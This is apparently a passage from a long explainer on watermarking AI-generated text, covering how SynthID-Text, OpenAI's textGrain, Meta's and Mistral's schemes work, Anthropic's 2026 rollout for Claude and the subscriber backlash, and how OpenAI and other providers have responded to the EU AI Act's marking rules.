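The length of a text is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it, because detection depends on the number of real choices. If only 10% of the tokens in a 400-token passage were evenly balanced choices, the detection rate at 1% false positives would be about 10%, compared with 94% in the example above. Reaching 94% again would take a passage about sixteen times as long, or some 6,400 tokens.

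Computer code leaves little room for a hidden mark because the model has few choices about what to write next. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token predictions in coding as nearly deterministic. Many facts also leave little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". It also points out that proofreading leaves few traces, since nearly all the words are the human author's and only the corrections can carry the mark. But the model has plenty of choices when it writes code comments or explains why Newton wrote the book.

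A short reply has the same shortage. With 100 tokens, a detector in the example would miss more than half of marked passages, which supports the Code's decision to exempt text under 200 tokens. But a limit based on length alone seems crude, because a poem of 150 tokens may carry a stronger mark than a page of arithmetic.

A distortion-free watermark cannot mark text when each token is already determined, and a better detector cannot change that. Aaronson gives the example of a list of the first hundred prime numbers, which GPT would write in the same way as anyone else. The same problem arises with any text, even literary text, when software runs a model at a "temperature" of zero, a setting under which it always takes the most likely token.

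A watermark that works well on one model may need longer passages to be detectable in its successor's text. Larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced SynthID-Text. Training on human feedback can narrow a model's choices further.

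### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as a version of it. Aaronson thinks SynthID-Text is based on his method. SynthID-Text keeps the keyed numbers but replaces the formula r^(1/p) with a knockout tournament.

The software first combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed. From this seed, several pseudorandom functions each give every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1. With three such functions, the tournament runs as follows:

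1. The software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher value under the first function goes through, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. The four winners meet in new pairs under the second function.
4. The last two meet under the third function, and the winner becomes the next token.

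To test a text, the detector recomputes all the values for its tokens and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5. If two tokens are equally likely, half of the first-round pairs contain both, and the winner of such a pair has a value of 1 three times out of four. The other pairs contain the same token twice, so the winner has a value of 1 half the time. First-round winners therefore average 0.625. When all the candidates are the same token, the average stays at 0.5.

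Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where code or a fact requires an exact output. A tournament has this effect without Claude having to recognise such places and switch the mark off. If the model gives "4" a probability of practically 100% after "2 + 2 =", all eight candidates in the tournament are "4", so "4" is chosen.

Dathathri and colleagues prove that matches between exactly two candidates leave the average probability of each token unchanged. If "grey" is matched against "overcast", each is equally likely to have the higher value, averaged over the keys. The winner is in effect a random pick from two ordinary draws, which is itself an ordinary draw. This fails with three candidates. If two copies of "grey" are matched against one "overcast", a fair pick would choose "grey" two times out of three. But both copies have the same value, so "grey" wins only seven times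 out of twelve. Larger matches give a stronger signal but change the model's probabilities. Google DeepMind offers both settings and used the distortion-free one for its main tests of quality.

Each additional round adds evidence per token, but less than the round before. After the first round, one of two equally likely tokens may already hold 75% of the places, so the next round has fewer mixed pairs to decide. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running that many would require more than a billion candidates for every token, so software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities.

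Because of the four-token window, replacing one word gives the detector the wrong values for that word and for up to four tokens after it. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only about 59% of the tokens are both unchanged and preceded by four unchanged tokens. If they replace 25%, only about 24% are. A few edits leave most of the signal in place, as Aaronson expected of a score summed over short runs of tokens, but moderate rewording weakens the signal more than the share of new words suggests.

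When the same four tokens recur in an answer, so do the keyed values, and under Aaronson's rule a model can get stuck repeating a phrase. SynthID-Text can therefore record the four-token windows it has used and make an ordinary random draw when one recurs. A well-designed detector counts each combination of window and token only once. Otherwise, text in which a person wrote the same slogan fifty times could get a high score from a single chance match.

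### OpenAI's entropy budget

Distortion-free watermarks are harmless on average over all keys, but a provider normally uses one key for a long time. With a fixed key and the same preceding words, Aaronson's rule always picks the same token, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer word for word. This is a problem for anyone who wants several drafts, and for software that generates many solutions and keeps the best. SynthID-Text reduces the problem by drawing new candidates each time, but its designers acknowledge that some variety between answers is still lost.

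Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report on its watermark, explained the issue to 樊 with an example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely on average across all keys, but any single key favors one of them. The provider should therefore be able to limit how much a single key can change the probabilities.

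OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, does this with an entropy budget. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the report, explains that a number called β sets the share of the model's entropy that the watermark may use. At β = 0, the model samples as usual without leaving a mark. As β rises, the mark becomes stronger and repeated answers become more alike. Aaronson's rule has no such control and uses all the entropy, because no randomness remains once the key is fixed.

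The report's example is a text that begins "The morning was". The candidates for the next word are "warm" (30%), "cold" (25%), "mild" (15%), and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" (10% each).

1. The key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into blocks, here {warm, calm}, {cold, sunny} and {mild, bright}. Their probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%.
2. The software sets up a number of equally likely columns, each with its own probabilities for the three blocks. The key determines which blocks each column should favour. The columns must average out to the original 40%, 35% and 25%, and together they must stay within the budget.
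3. The key selects one column. In the example, it gives the blocks 4%, 69% and 27%.
4. The software draws a block at random from these new probabilities, and then a word from the block in the original proportions. In the example, the result is "cold".

Under this key, the chance of "cold" rises from 25% to 49% and that of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. The final draw is still random, so a second attempt could produce "mild" or "sunny". The selected column has about a fifth less entropy than the original distribution. The budget is an average over keys, so a particular key may reduce entropy by more or less than β at a particular word.

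The second step is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) formally defines the software's task as maximising the match with the keyed numbers, subject to the budget and the fixed averages. Working with blocks instead of the whole vocabulary keeps this manageable. The detector then looks up the keyed number for each token's block and column, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and adds up the same −ln(1 − r) scores as before.

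The variety makes the mark somewhat harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied very long texts of n tokens in which people have replaced most of the marked words and the remaining choices are nearly forced. In their analysis, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks like n^(−a), and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like n^(−b). With a fixed number of columns and a fixed budget, a test can detect textGrain's mark in the long run only if a + b is below 1/2. Aaronson's scheme requires 2a + b to be below 1, which is a weaker condition whenever b is above zero. If b is 0.4, for example, a must be below 0.1 for textGrain but only below 0.3 for Aaronson's scheme.

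This theorem is about limits, so it does not give a detection rate for a 500-word essay. It also does not show that entropy budgets are flawed in general. The same paper constructs a small artificial scheme that has an equal entropy loss but remains detectable where textGrain is not, and attributes the weakness to the limited number of columns. When the model's choices stay reasonably open, b is zero and the two conditions are the same.

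### Two keys or many

Meta and Mistral restore variety by using more than one key. In TextSeal, the software chooses randomly between two keys for each token, so two answers to the same question soon diverge. The detector has no record of these choices, so it has to compute a score under each key and average the two, although only one key carries any signal for a given token.

In their paper on TextSeal2, Sander and colleagues calculate how much this weakens detection. If both keys are equally likely, averaging halves the signal but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2, so the detector needs about twice as much text. In the 200-token example above, the detection rate would drop from 68% to about 38%. Ignoring the forced tokens would raise it to about 78%, which shows why TextSeal combines the two keys with a detector that weights tokens by entropy.

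TextSeal2 avoids the averaging. For each candidate token, it merges the numbers from the two keys into one and mixes in some fresh random noise. The merged number depends on both keys, so the detector can reconstruct it exactly for every token. The noise provides the variety, and the designers can set its strength. Meta could also publish one key so that anyone could run a weaker test for the watermark, and keep the other for a full check and for exposing attempts to manipulate the public signal. The Code currently permits restrictions on text detectors, and this approach might in time offer a way around them.

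Mistral presented its own solution, Keyrings, on 2 December 2026. It holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, without revealing which. Every token of an answer carries a signal from the same set, and a second request with the same prompt will probably use a different one. The number of sets limits the variety, and Mistral tried between 1 and 64. Keyrings can also add private noise in much the same way as TextSeal2, which weakens detection slightly.

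The detector again doesn't know which set was in use. A simple version would test a passage against each set in turn, and each test could raise a false alarm. With 16 sets, each test would have to be 16 times stricter to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. In the worked example, this would lower the detection rate from 68% to about 35% at 200 tokens, but only from 94% to about 77% at 400. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, recovers some statistical power by weighting tokens according to their probability. It reports a p-value, an upper limit on how often unmarked text would score as high by chance. Mistral has proved the method's guarantees in the proof checker Lean.

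### Keeping the model fast

Providers also want a watermark that works with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. It keeps the drafts that pass and replaces the first one that fails. The final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly, but some of its tokens come from the replacement step, about a third in experiments by Sander and colleagues.

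If the software draws the replacements with ordinary random numbers, they carry no mark. If it simply reuses the same keyed numbers, it distorts the probabilities, because the token chosen in the first draw has changed the odds for all the others. Dathathri and colleagues proposed two methods for SynthID-Text, one that preserves the strength of the mark but may slow the model down, and one that preserves speed but may weaken the mark. TextSeal uses its second key for the replacements. OpenAI's method for textGrain keeps more of the signal, but in Meta's tests the model produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

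TextSeal2 uses a second race to decide which drafted tokens to keep and what to put in place of the first rejected one. When the drafted token reaches the end of its lane, every other token still has some distance to go. Because exponential distributions are memoryless, these remaining distances are as random as the original ones, yet the key still determines them up to the added noise. The software can therefore run the second race over them. The replacement carries the same mark as the rest of the text, and the large model accepts as many drafts as it would without a watermark.

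## What did Anthropic do, and why did some users object?

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and announced in August that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate, for users worldwide. Some subscribers cancelled in protest. Those who gave reasons mostly feared that a client, an employer or a university would mistake work they had only edited or translated with Claude for work Claude had written. Several writers complained instead that Anthropic had first promised a watermark that left the text's meaning unchanged, and explained only later that the watermark lies in the choice of words. By early December Anthropic was marking text from 19 models, but most people still had no way to test for the mark.

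### The August announcement

Anthropic set out its plans on a help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which it updated on 10 August, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) was among the first reports the next day. Anthropic committed to marking the output of every model it launched from 2 August and to adding marks to older models during the transition period. It gave no date for the older models, although the law had set a deadline of 2 December. In a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), it also promised to help "users and other third parties" detect the marks, but it did not yet have a detector.

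A longer explainer followed on Friday 14 August. There Anthropic named the method, a version of Google's SynthID-Text, and listed its main limits.

### What the watermark covers

Anthropic applies the watermark at the level of the model, so users cannot avoid it by switching to another Anthropic product. It covers the chat app, the programming tool Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork, Claude Tag, and the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. It also covers text from Claude on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A shop that builds a customer service assistant on Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore sends its customers marked replies, even if it does not know about Article 50. Anthropic advises such companies to work out for themselves what the Article requires of them.

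Claude attaches Content Credentials only when it creates a file, and not every platform offers file creation. Claude does not generate audio or video, so there is none to mark. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that this makes Anthropic's task narrower than Google's, because Gemini generates both.

The Code would have allowed Anthropic to leave free-form text of under 200 tokens unmarked. Anthropic's help page lists no such exception. According to the page, the watermark applies to "all generated text" from the supported models, though the signal may be too weak to detect in very short passages.

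### What it reveals about the user

A detector for Claude's watermark estimates how likely it is that Claude helped produce a text. According to Anthropic, nothing in the watermark or its key identifies the user, the organisation or the conversation. A provider could in principle identify a customer from a text by giving each customer a separate key, but Anthropic's statement rules this out. The company also says that the watermark does not affect who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

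The watermark also does not show how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the full watermark, because Claude chose every English word.

This anonymity does little to help a freelancer, whose client already knows who sent the text. The client could still learn that Claude was involved, and several of the users who cancelled were worried about that.

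Anthropic says it also marks text generated for people outside the EU because it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and it promises to keep looking at other approaches. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka wondered why the technique could not be limited to EU users, since it works only at the moment of generation and needs no retraining. Anthropic's explainer gives no details of the technical difficulty.

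### The cancelled subscriptions

Business Insider reported on 14 August that dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark. It interviewed four users who said they had cancelled, and some users showed it confirmations. Anthropic told the publication that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, gives the users' reasons in some detail:

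- Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, subscribed to Claude Max, a plan that starts at 100 dollars a month. He worried that the mark would stay on his own writing after Claude had merely translated it, checked the spelling, corrected citations or lightly summarised a passage. That could cause trouble in academic and professional settings with strict rules on AI.
- Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, uses AI to review code and to translate. He feared that marked code might start arguments over whose work it was, or trigger penalty clauses in his contracts. The watermark also prompted him to look at Chinese providers.
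- Richard Echols, an AI consultant in the US state of Georgia, prepares documents for businesses with Claude. He objected that the mark could appear even when he had written the material himself and used Claude only to revise it.
- Santiago Alessandro Rivera Martínez, who founded the digital agency Directa, was more concerned about dependence on one supplier. A provider can change the rules of a workflow that its customers have built entirely on its software, and he wanted to be able to take his elsewhere.

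A fifth user, Stevan Bogosavljević, a software engineer from Montenegro, also left, but his departure is weaker evidence of a backlash because he had already quit in July over declining quality and limited access to Anthropic's best models. The watermark only made him more certain of his decision.

Some users had less sympathetic reasons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some subscribers admitted they wanted to hide that AI had done their work from clients or teachers who expected human work. Others resented a European rule. One asked why he should watermark his work when he was not an EU citizen.

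It is hard to tell how many people left. People who announce a cancellation on X are not a representative sample, and Gizmodo observes that users regularly make such announcements about AI companies. Some of those leaving that week also blamed an unrelated newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic published no figures, and its statement covered only the first few days. It also had an interest in keeping things calm because it was weeks away from a stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report that John Gruber mentions in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so it could lose dozens of individual subscribers without its totals visibly changing. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New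 AI Watermark* (2026) found a real backlash but no evidence of "material churn", which seems fair.

Most of these users had probably never received a watermarked text from Claude. 凤凰网 says the watermark has been in use since 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic was still writing that "future Claude models" would have it. So the users were objecting mostly to what might happen to their work after it left Claude, and hardly to any decline they had noticed in Claude's answers.

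### Were the users' fears justified?

Villarroya, Rajtmajer and Echols cancelled on the Tuesday or Wednesday, before Anthropic published its explainer on the Friday. The explainer would have eased their worries about spelling checks, corrected citations and most program code, which can carry little of the watermark.

They were right about translation, however, since a translated text is marked throughout. Echols's case falls in between. If Claude changed a few words in each paragraph, the mark might be too faint to detect, but if it rewrote most of the sentences, the document could well test positive even though the facts and the argument were his.

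Business writing raises the same problem on a larger scale. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up, translate or format a colleague's draft release could be putting an AI signature on it. Jeff Gamet, a columnist quoted by Daring Fireball, expected people who had used Claude only for proofreading to be falsely accused. He also wondered whether his own post would test positive because he had copied a quotation from Anthropic's website into it. A short quotation is unlikely to have that effect in a long article, because the unmarked words around it dilute the signal. Anthropic says that mixing marked text with other writing can make the mark undetectable.

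Anthropic states that a positive result does not prove authorship. But an employer that bans AI may not care about the difference between using AI and having it write the text, and a contract that forbids any use of AI makes that difference irrelevant.

The watermark also had defenders. Aadit Sheth, co-founder of a communications firm for executives, argued on X that readers should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's own thinking. The watermark serves this aim only roughly, because it marks text the same way whether Claude came up with the ideas or only translated them. Other supporters hoped it would help developers keep AI-written text out of the training data for new models.

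### Did Anthropic promise more than it could support?

Gruber first called the help page "infuriatingly opaque" in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026). Despite its title, the page did not explain how Claude marks content. He guessed that Claude would insert invisible characters between the visible ones. A Reddit thread had already correctly suggested that the mark was a pattern in the choice of words, but Gruber could not see how such a method would leave the meaning unchanged, as Anthropic said it did.

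After the explainer appeared he returned to the subject and wrote that his mistake had been to take Anthropic at its word. The two texts differ as follows:

| | Help page, 10 August | Explainer, 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Method | An "imperceptible watermark" in the text itself | Word choices that depend on a secret key; no hidden characters |
| Effect on the text | "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" | No "practical impact on the quality or content" |
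| Evidence for this | None given | Internal tests, without figures, and Google's tests on Gemini |
| Editing by the user | The mark may survive some of it | Light editing probably leaves the mark; replacing every word removes it |
| Detection | Help for users and third parties, without a date | A detection API "soon" |

In the explainer, Anthropic is more careful about how watermarking affects the text, but not consistently. It writes that a sentence means "largely the same" whether the model picks "overcast" or "grey", which is a weaker claim than saying the meaning stays the same. Later it states without qualification that watermarking does not change the meaning for the reader.

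The blogger Michael Tsai (2026), in a post also titled *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content*, thought this involved some sleight of hand. Google had tested whether people saw a difference in quality, while Anthropic claimed there was no difference in meaning. Google's study was also from 2024 and had not tested Claude.

One of Tsai's readers defended Anthropic in the comments, arguing that Claude already chooses at random among suitable words and gives different answers to the same question, so a watermark makes its output different but not necessarily worse. This helps Anthropic's case considerably, because if there was never a single "original" answer, the watermark cannot have changed its meaning. But people could hardly have read the help page this way on 11 August, since the argument depends on a method that Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

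Tsai later accepted that the effect could be very small. He noted that a method can preserve the overall frequency of words and still affect the meaning of a particular passage, and that Anthropic had not said which trade-offs it made. Anthropic describes changing only the source of the randomness, which fits the distortion-free setting of Google's method, but its explainer does not give the setting Claude uses, a detection rate or a false positive rate.

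The complaint about candour therefore seems largely justified, even to someone who believes marked text is just as good. Anthropic asked its customers to accept a strong claim, withheld the information they needed to judge it for several days, and then offered evidence for a somewhat weaker claim. Michael Lopp, a writer who has had to deal with EU regulation himself, had some sympathy with the company's position but still called the announcement "tone-deaf" and "clumsy". In early December the help page still contained the original promise about meaning, quality and readability, and described the watermark without mentioning word choice.

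Gruber also came to doubt the stated motive. In a remark of 24 August that Tsai reproduces, he suspected that Anthropic and Google wanted the watermark mainly to avoid training future models on their own output. This is speculation. The watermark could well serve that purpose, but the Code requires signatories to watermark text anyway, so the AI Act is enough to explain why Anthropic introduced it.

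### The older models

Anthropic left some of its older models until shortly before the deadline of 2 December. In early November, Anthropic's list showed text watermarks for 14 models. Four others had a single tick, apparently for Content Credentials only. By 3 December the list had grown to 19 models, all with text watermarks:

| Claude models | Text watermark in early November | Text watermark on 3 December |
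|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, but unreliable on non-default settings | Unchanged |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | Apparently not | Yes, but unreliable on non-default settings |
| Opus 3 | Not listed | Yes, but unreliable on non-default settings |

The settings are temperature, top_p and top_k, which control how the software draws the next token. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Top_k restricts the draw to a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and top_p restricts it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. Developers adjust these settings to make a model more predictable or more varied.

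For six older models, Anthropic warns that text "may not reliably carry" the watermark if any of the three settings has a non-default value. This is unavoidable at a temperature of zero, because the model has no choice between words and no distortion-free watermark can work. At other settings the model still has choices, and Google's tournament can in principle draw its candidates from the adjusted probabilities. Anthropic does not explain why the watermark might be unreliable at those settings in its older models.

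The gap makes it easy to get unmarked text from Claude, since a developer might obtain it from Opus 4.6 by changing one number. The gap will matter less as Anthropic retires these models. Until then, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether a more reliable watermark was technically feasible, which is the test in Article 50(2).

### Access to the detector

When Anthropic announced a detection API in August, it gave the impression that ordinary users would be able to use it. 凤凰网 reported plans for a free service that would let users and third parties check text themselves. The explainer also said the watermark would let "you" check whether Claude had probably generated a text. Gruber replied that only Anthropic could check, because only Anthropic had the key.

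On 20 November, Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test Claude's text for a watermark. The detector is in what Anthropic calls a private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers and the other groups that the Code favours may apply for access through an online form. In early November, Anthropic also offered it to enterprises that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act, but by December it had changed the wording to "select enterprises".

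The Code allows this restriction for text, so Anthropic is not breaking its commitments by keeping the preview closed. For files it has gone further, with a free Content Checker that anyone can use to look for Claude's Content Credentials.

The restriction partly protects the people who cancelled. A small business that commissions a translation from a freelancer would not normally qualify for access, so it could not test the result. But this protection may be temporary. Anthropic plans to widen access, and the Code requires any replacement detector to recognise old marks, so a client who cannot test a document in 2026 may be able to test it later.

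Anthropic has given no date for opening the detector to the public. Until it does, an accused freelancer normally cannot run the test. Tsai was also uneasy that anyone who checks a text has to submit it to the provider and gets back a result that nobody else can verify.

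## How have OpenAI and other providers responded?

OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text about three years before Anthropic announced one, but chose not to use it. It did not introduce a text watermark until October 2026. The watermark is on by default in the EU, and elsewhere it applies only to API customers who switch it on. Google was already marking Gemini's text before the law required it. Meta and Mistral have published their own methods. Microsoft has signed the Code, but xAI has not. Marking is hardest to ensure for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a watermark.

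### The watermark that OpenAI held back

Aaronson was working on text watermarks at OpenAI in 2022. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had had a watermark and a detector ready for about a year. According to The Verge's summary of the report, *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, people inside OpenAI disagreed about releasing them, since doing so seemed responsible but could cost the company money. In a survey, some ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it watermarked its text.

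OpenAI gave other reasons in public. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (2024) that the method was "technically promising" but carried important risks, because bad actors could get round it and it could disproportionately affect "groups like non-English speakers". TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* describes the worry more broadly, as harm to people who use ChatGPT for harmless purposes.

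People who write English as a second language have more reason to let ChatGPT translate or polish their work, so more of their honest writing would carry the watermark. The detector tests for a keyed pattern, so it isn't especially likely to mistake the English they write themselves for a machine's.

In 2023 OpenAI shut down an earlier tool for recognising AI text because of its "low rate of accuracy". A watermark avoids part of that problem because the detector checks only for OpenAI's own mark, not for whether the text sounds artificial.

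Both risks remained in October 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that month that people can easily rewrite or translate marked text, and work that ChatGPT has only translated still carries the full mark. But the change in the law had also changed the commercial incentives, because a user who dislikes watermarks is less likely to leave ChatGPT if its main competitors have to mark their text too.

Google's experience suggests that OpenAI may have overestimated the commercial risk. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper on the public reaction to Claude's watermark, notes that text watermarking was already in use at scale and that Google had given much the same assurances as Anthropic. But Anthropic's disclosure brought the technology to wider attention. Most Gemini users had probably never heard of the watermark, so their loyalty is only weak evidence of what ChatGPT users would have done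 after a public announcement.

### OpenAI's statements in June and July 2026

OpenAI announced its support for the Code on 11 June, one day after the final text appeared. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) endorses the Code and "the ambition behind it", and mentions that the company contributed to the drafting.

This was a fairly easy promise for images, because OpenAI had been adding C2PA metadata to them since 2024 and had recently added Google's SynthID watermark. When it introduced SynthID, OpenAI said it had also used visible watermarks in its video generator, Sora, and an audio watermark in its speech system, Voice Engine.

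The June statement contains no plan for text, though it calls for the Code to stay "grounded in methods that work in practice" and flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques. This seems most relevant to text, where the methods are weakest. But the Code offers signatories little flexibility for text above the 200-token limit.

On 31 July, two days before Article 50 began to apply, OpenAI first hinted at a plan. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) reported that the company was extending its marks to audio and working on text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". An OpenAI help page from August listed marks for images and audio only, and described marks for text as a goal.

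The wording was somewhat optimistic, because neither the AI Act nor the Code lets a provider wait for standards to mature. The delay was probably lawful, because ChatGPT was on the market before 2 August, which gave OpenAI until 2 December to mark its text.

### The plan of 5 October

OpenAI published its plan for text on 5 October, in OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). It called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and proposed to introduce them in phases:

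- **ChatGPT and Codex.** Eligible users in the EU, on all plans, would start to receive watermarked text "over the coming weeks". Codex is OpenAI's programming tool.
- **The API.** Customers in any country could switch the watermark on for selected models from 5 October. It stays off unless they do so. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies to offer the option to customers who use its models through them.
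- **The detector.** Researchers and expert organisations could apply for access, which OpenAI would decide case by case. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user, the prompt or the conversation.

OpenAI stressed that it was not making the watermark "a global default at launch". It said that starting regionally gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as quoted by Rijo. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company has not said whether the watermark will eventually be the default everywhere.

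Rijo also found that OpenAI's documents don't identify the selected models or the criteria that make ChatGPT or Codex output eligible. Criteria that exclude only very short answers would match the Code, but OpenAI would need another justification for excluding whole kinds of longer text.

It is also uncertain how well the watermark works across the EU's 24 official languages. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's report on the watermark, told 樊 that the method works with any language in principle, because it changes only how the software picks words. But settings tuned for English, including the entropy budget, cannot simply carry over to Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and different statistical patterns. The same is presumably true, perhaps to a lesser degree, of Finnish or Hungarian. It is unclear how many European languages OpenAI has tuned its watermark for.

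The plan also casts some doubt on Anthropic's explanation that it marks text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI evidently believes it can do this in its own apps, where users have accounts and connect directly. This is harder in the API, where a provider can see which company is sending requests but often not where the reader lives. OpenAI left the decision there to its customers, who are more likely to know.

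Anyone can use OpenAI's checking tool for pictures and sound. OpenAI keeps the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Abu-Fadel notes that a newsroom could still apply for access if it meets OpenAI's criteria. The company also intends to release the watermarking technology as open source. This would let outsiders examine it and use it in their own systems, but they still could not test ChatGPT's text without OpenAI's key.

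### What was running by 2 December?

The "coming weeks" promised in early October should have ended well before the deadline. But OpenAI appears to have made no public statement that the watermark had reached every eligible user in the EU by 2 December. The entries for 26 and 27 October in OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announce email and calendar plugins and a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, without mentioning watermarks.

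OpenAI may still have met the deadline, because users cannot see a watermark and the company could have switched it on without an announcement. An approved researcher with an account in the EU could check by collecting a few dozen long answers from ChatGPT and running them through the detector. Most other people have to take OpenAI's October plan on trust.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on 26 October. The date by which it had to start marking Terra's text depends on whether a new model makes a chatbot a new system, and the AI Act has no clear rule on this. If ChatGPT became a new system, the grace period did not apply and the text needed a mark from the first day. If it remained the same system, OpenAI had until 2 December. OpenAI has not said publicly when it began marking Terra's text.

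### Is an opt-in API enough?

The marking duty falls on providers of AI systems, but OpenAI's API mostly supplies models, which other companies build into systems. The European Commission confirms that providers of models are "not directly bound" by the duty, although they may sign the Code. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

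If a travel agency in Vienna builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API and offers it under its own name, the agency is the chatbot's provider and must make sure its answers are marked. OpenAI supplies marking as an option, which the agency has to turn on. The Code does not change this, because it leaves marking at the model level voluntary.

OpenAI can therefore make a good case that an API with opt-in marking meets its own obligations. The case is weaker where OpenAI also supplies tools, stored conversations and ready-made agents, because an authority could argue that such a package is already a general-purpose AI system, which Article 50(2) expressly covers. OpenAI would then have to ensure that the output is marked, and leaving marking off by default would not meet that duty, even if customers could turn it on.

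The travel agency may have trouble complying even if it knows the law. If OpenAI offers no watermark for the model it uses, the agency cannot add the usual kind itself, because the words are chosen on OpenAI's servers. It would have to switch models or mark the text another way.

The agency's text must also be detectable, but the agency does not have the key needed to detect it. If the agency signs the Code, it must arrange access to a detector at least for verified experts, but OpenAI decides which of them may use the only detector that works. In its customer guidance, OpenAI reminds customers that they are responsible for their own legal obligations. On the same page, it promises marks that customers can pass on "without additional investment". This is a fair description of images, which arrive already marked, but not of text.

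The default will probably matter more than the legal argument. A small firm that has never heard of Article 50 will get marked text from a current Claude model and unmarked text from OpenAI's API. OpenAI's default spares companies with no European customers a mark they don't need, but it also makes it likely that some European products will lack marks because nobody changed a setting.

### Who has signed, and who marks text?

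By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section of the Code for providers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission. Some signed both, so there were 266 signatories in total. The providers that signed include most of the large Western AI companies, the German developer Aleph Alpha, the Canadian developer Cohere and the image company Black Forest Labs. The list for providers does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

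The table shows the public position in early December 2026. "Not confirmed" means that there is no clear public statement either way.

| Provider | Signed as provider | Text watermark | Region | Access to text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | In 19 Claude models | Worldwide | Private preview for eligible organisations |
| OpenAI | Yes | ChatGPT and Codex by default, API on request | EU by default, API worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
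| Google | Yes | In Gemini | No EU-only limit known | Portal announced in 2025, with a waiting list |
| Mistral | Yes | Method published on 2 December; products not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Meta | Yes | Methods published; use in products not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not confirmed for Copilot | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI | No | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

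Google had the least to change because it had already built SynthID-Text into Gemini. In May 2025 it announced a detection portal with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for images and audio, and Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. Using similar methods does not give Google and Anthropic a common text detector, because Google would need Anthropic's key to find the mark in Claude's text.

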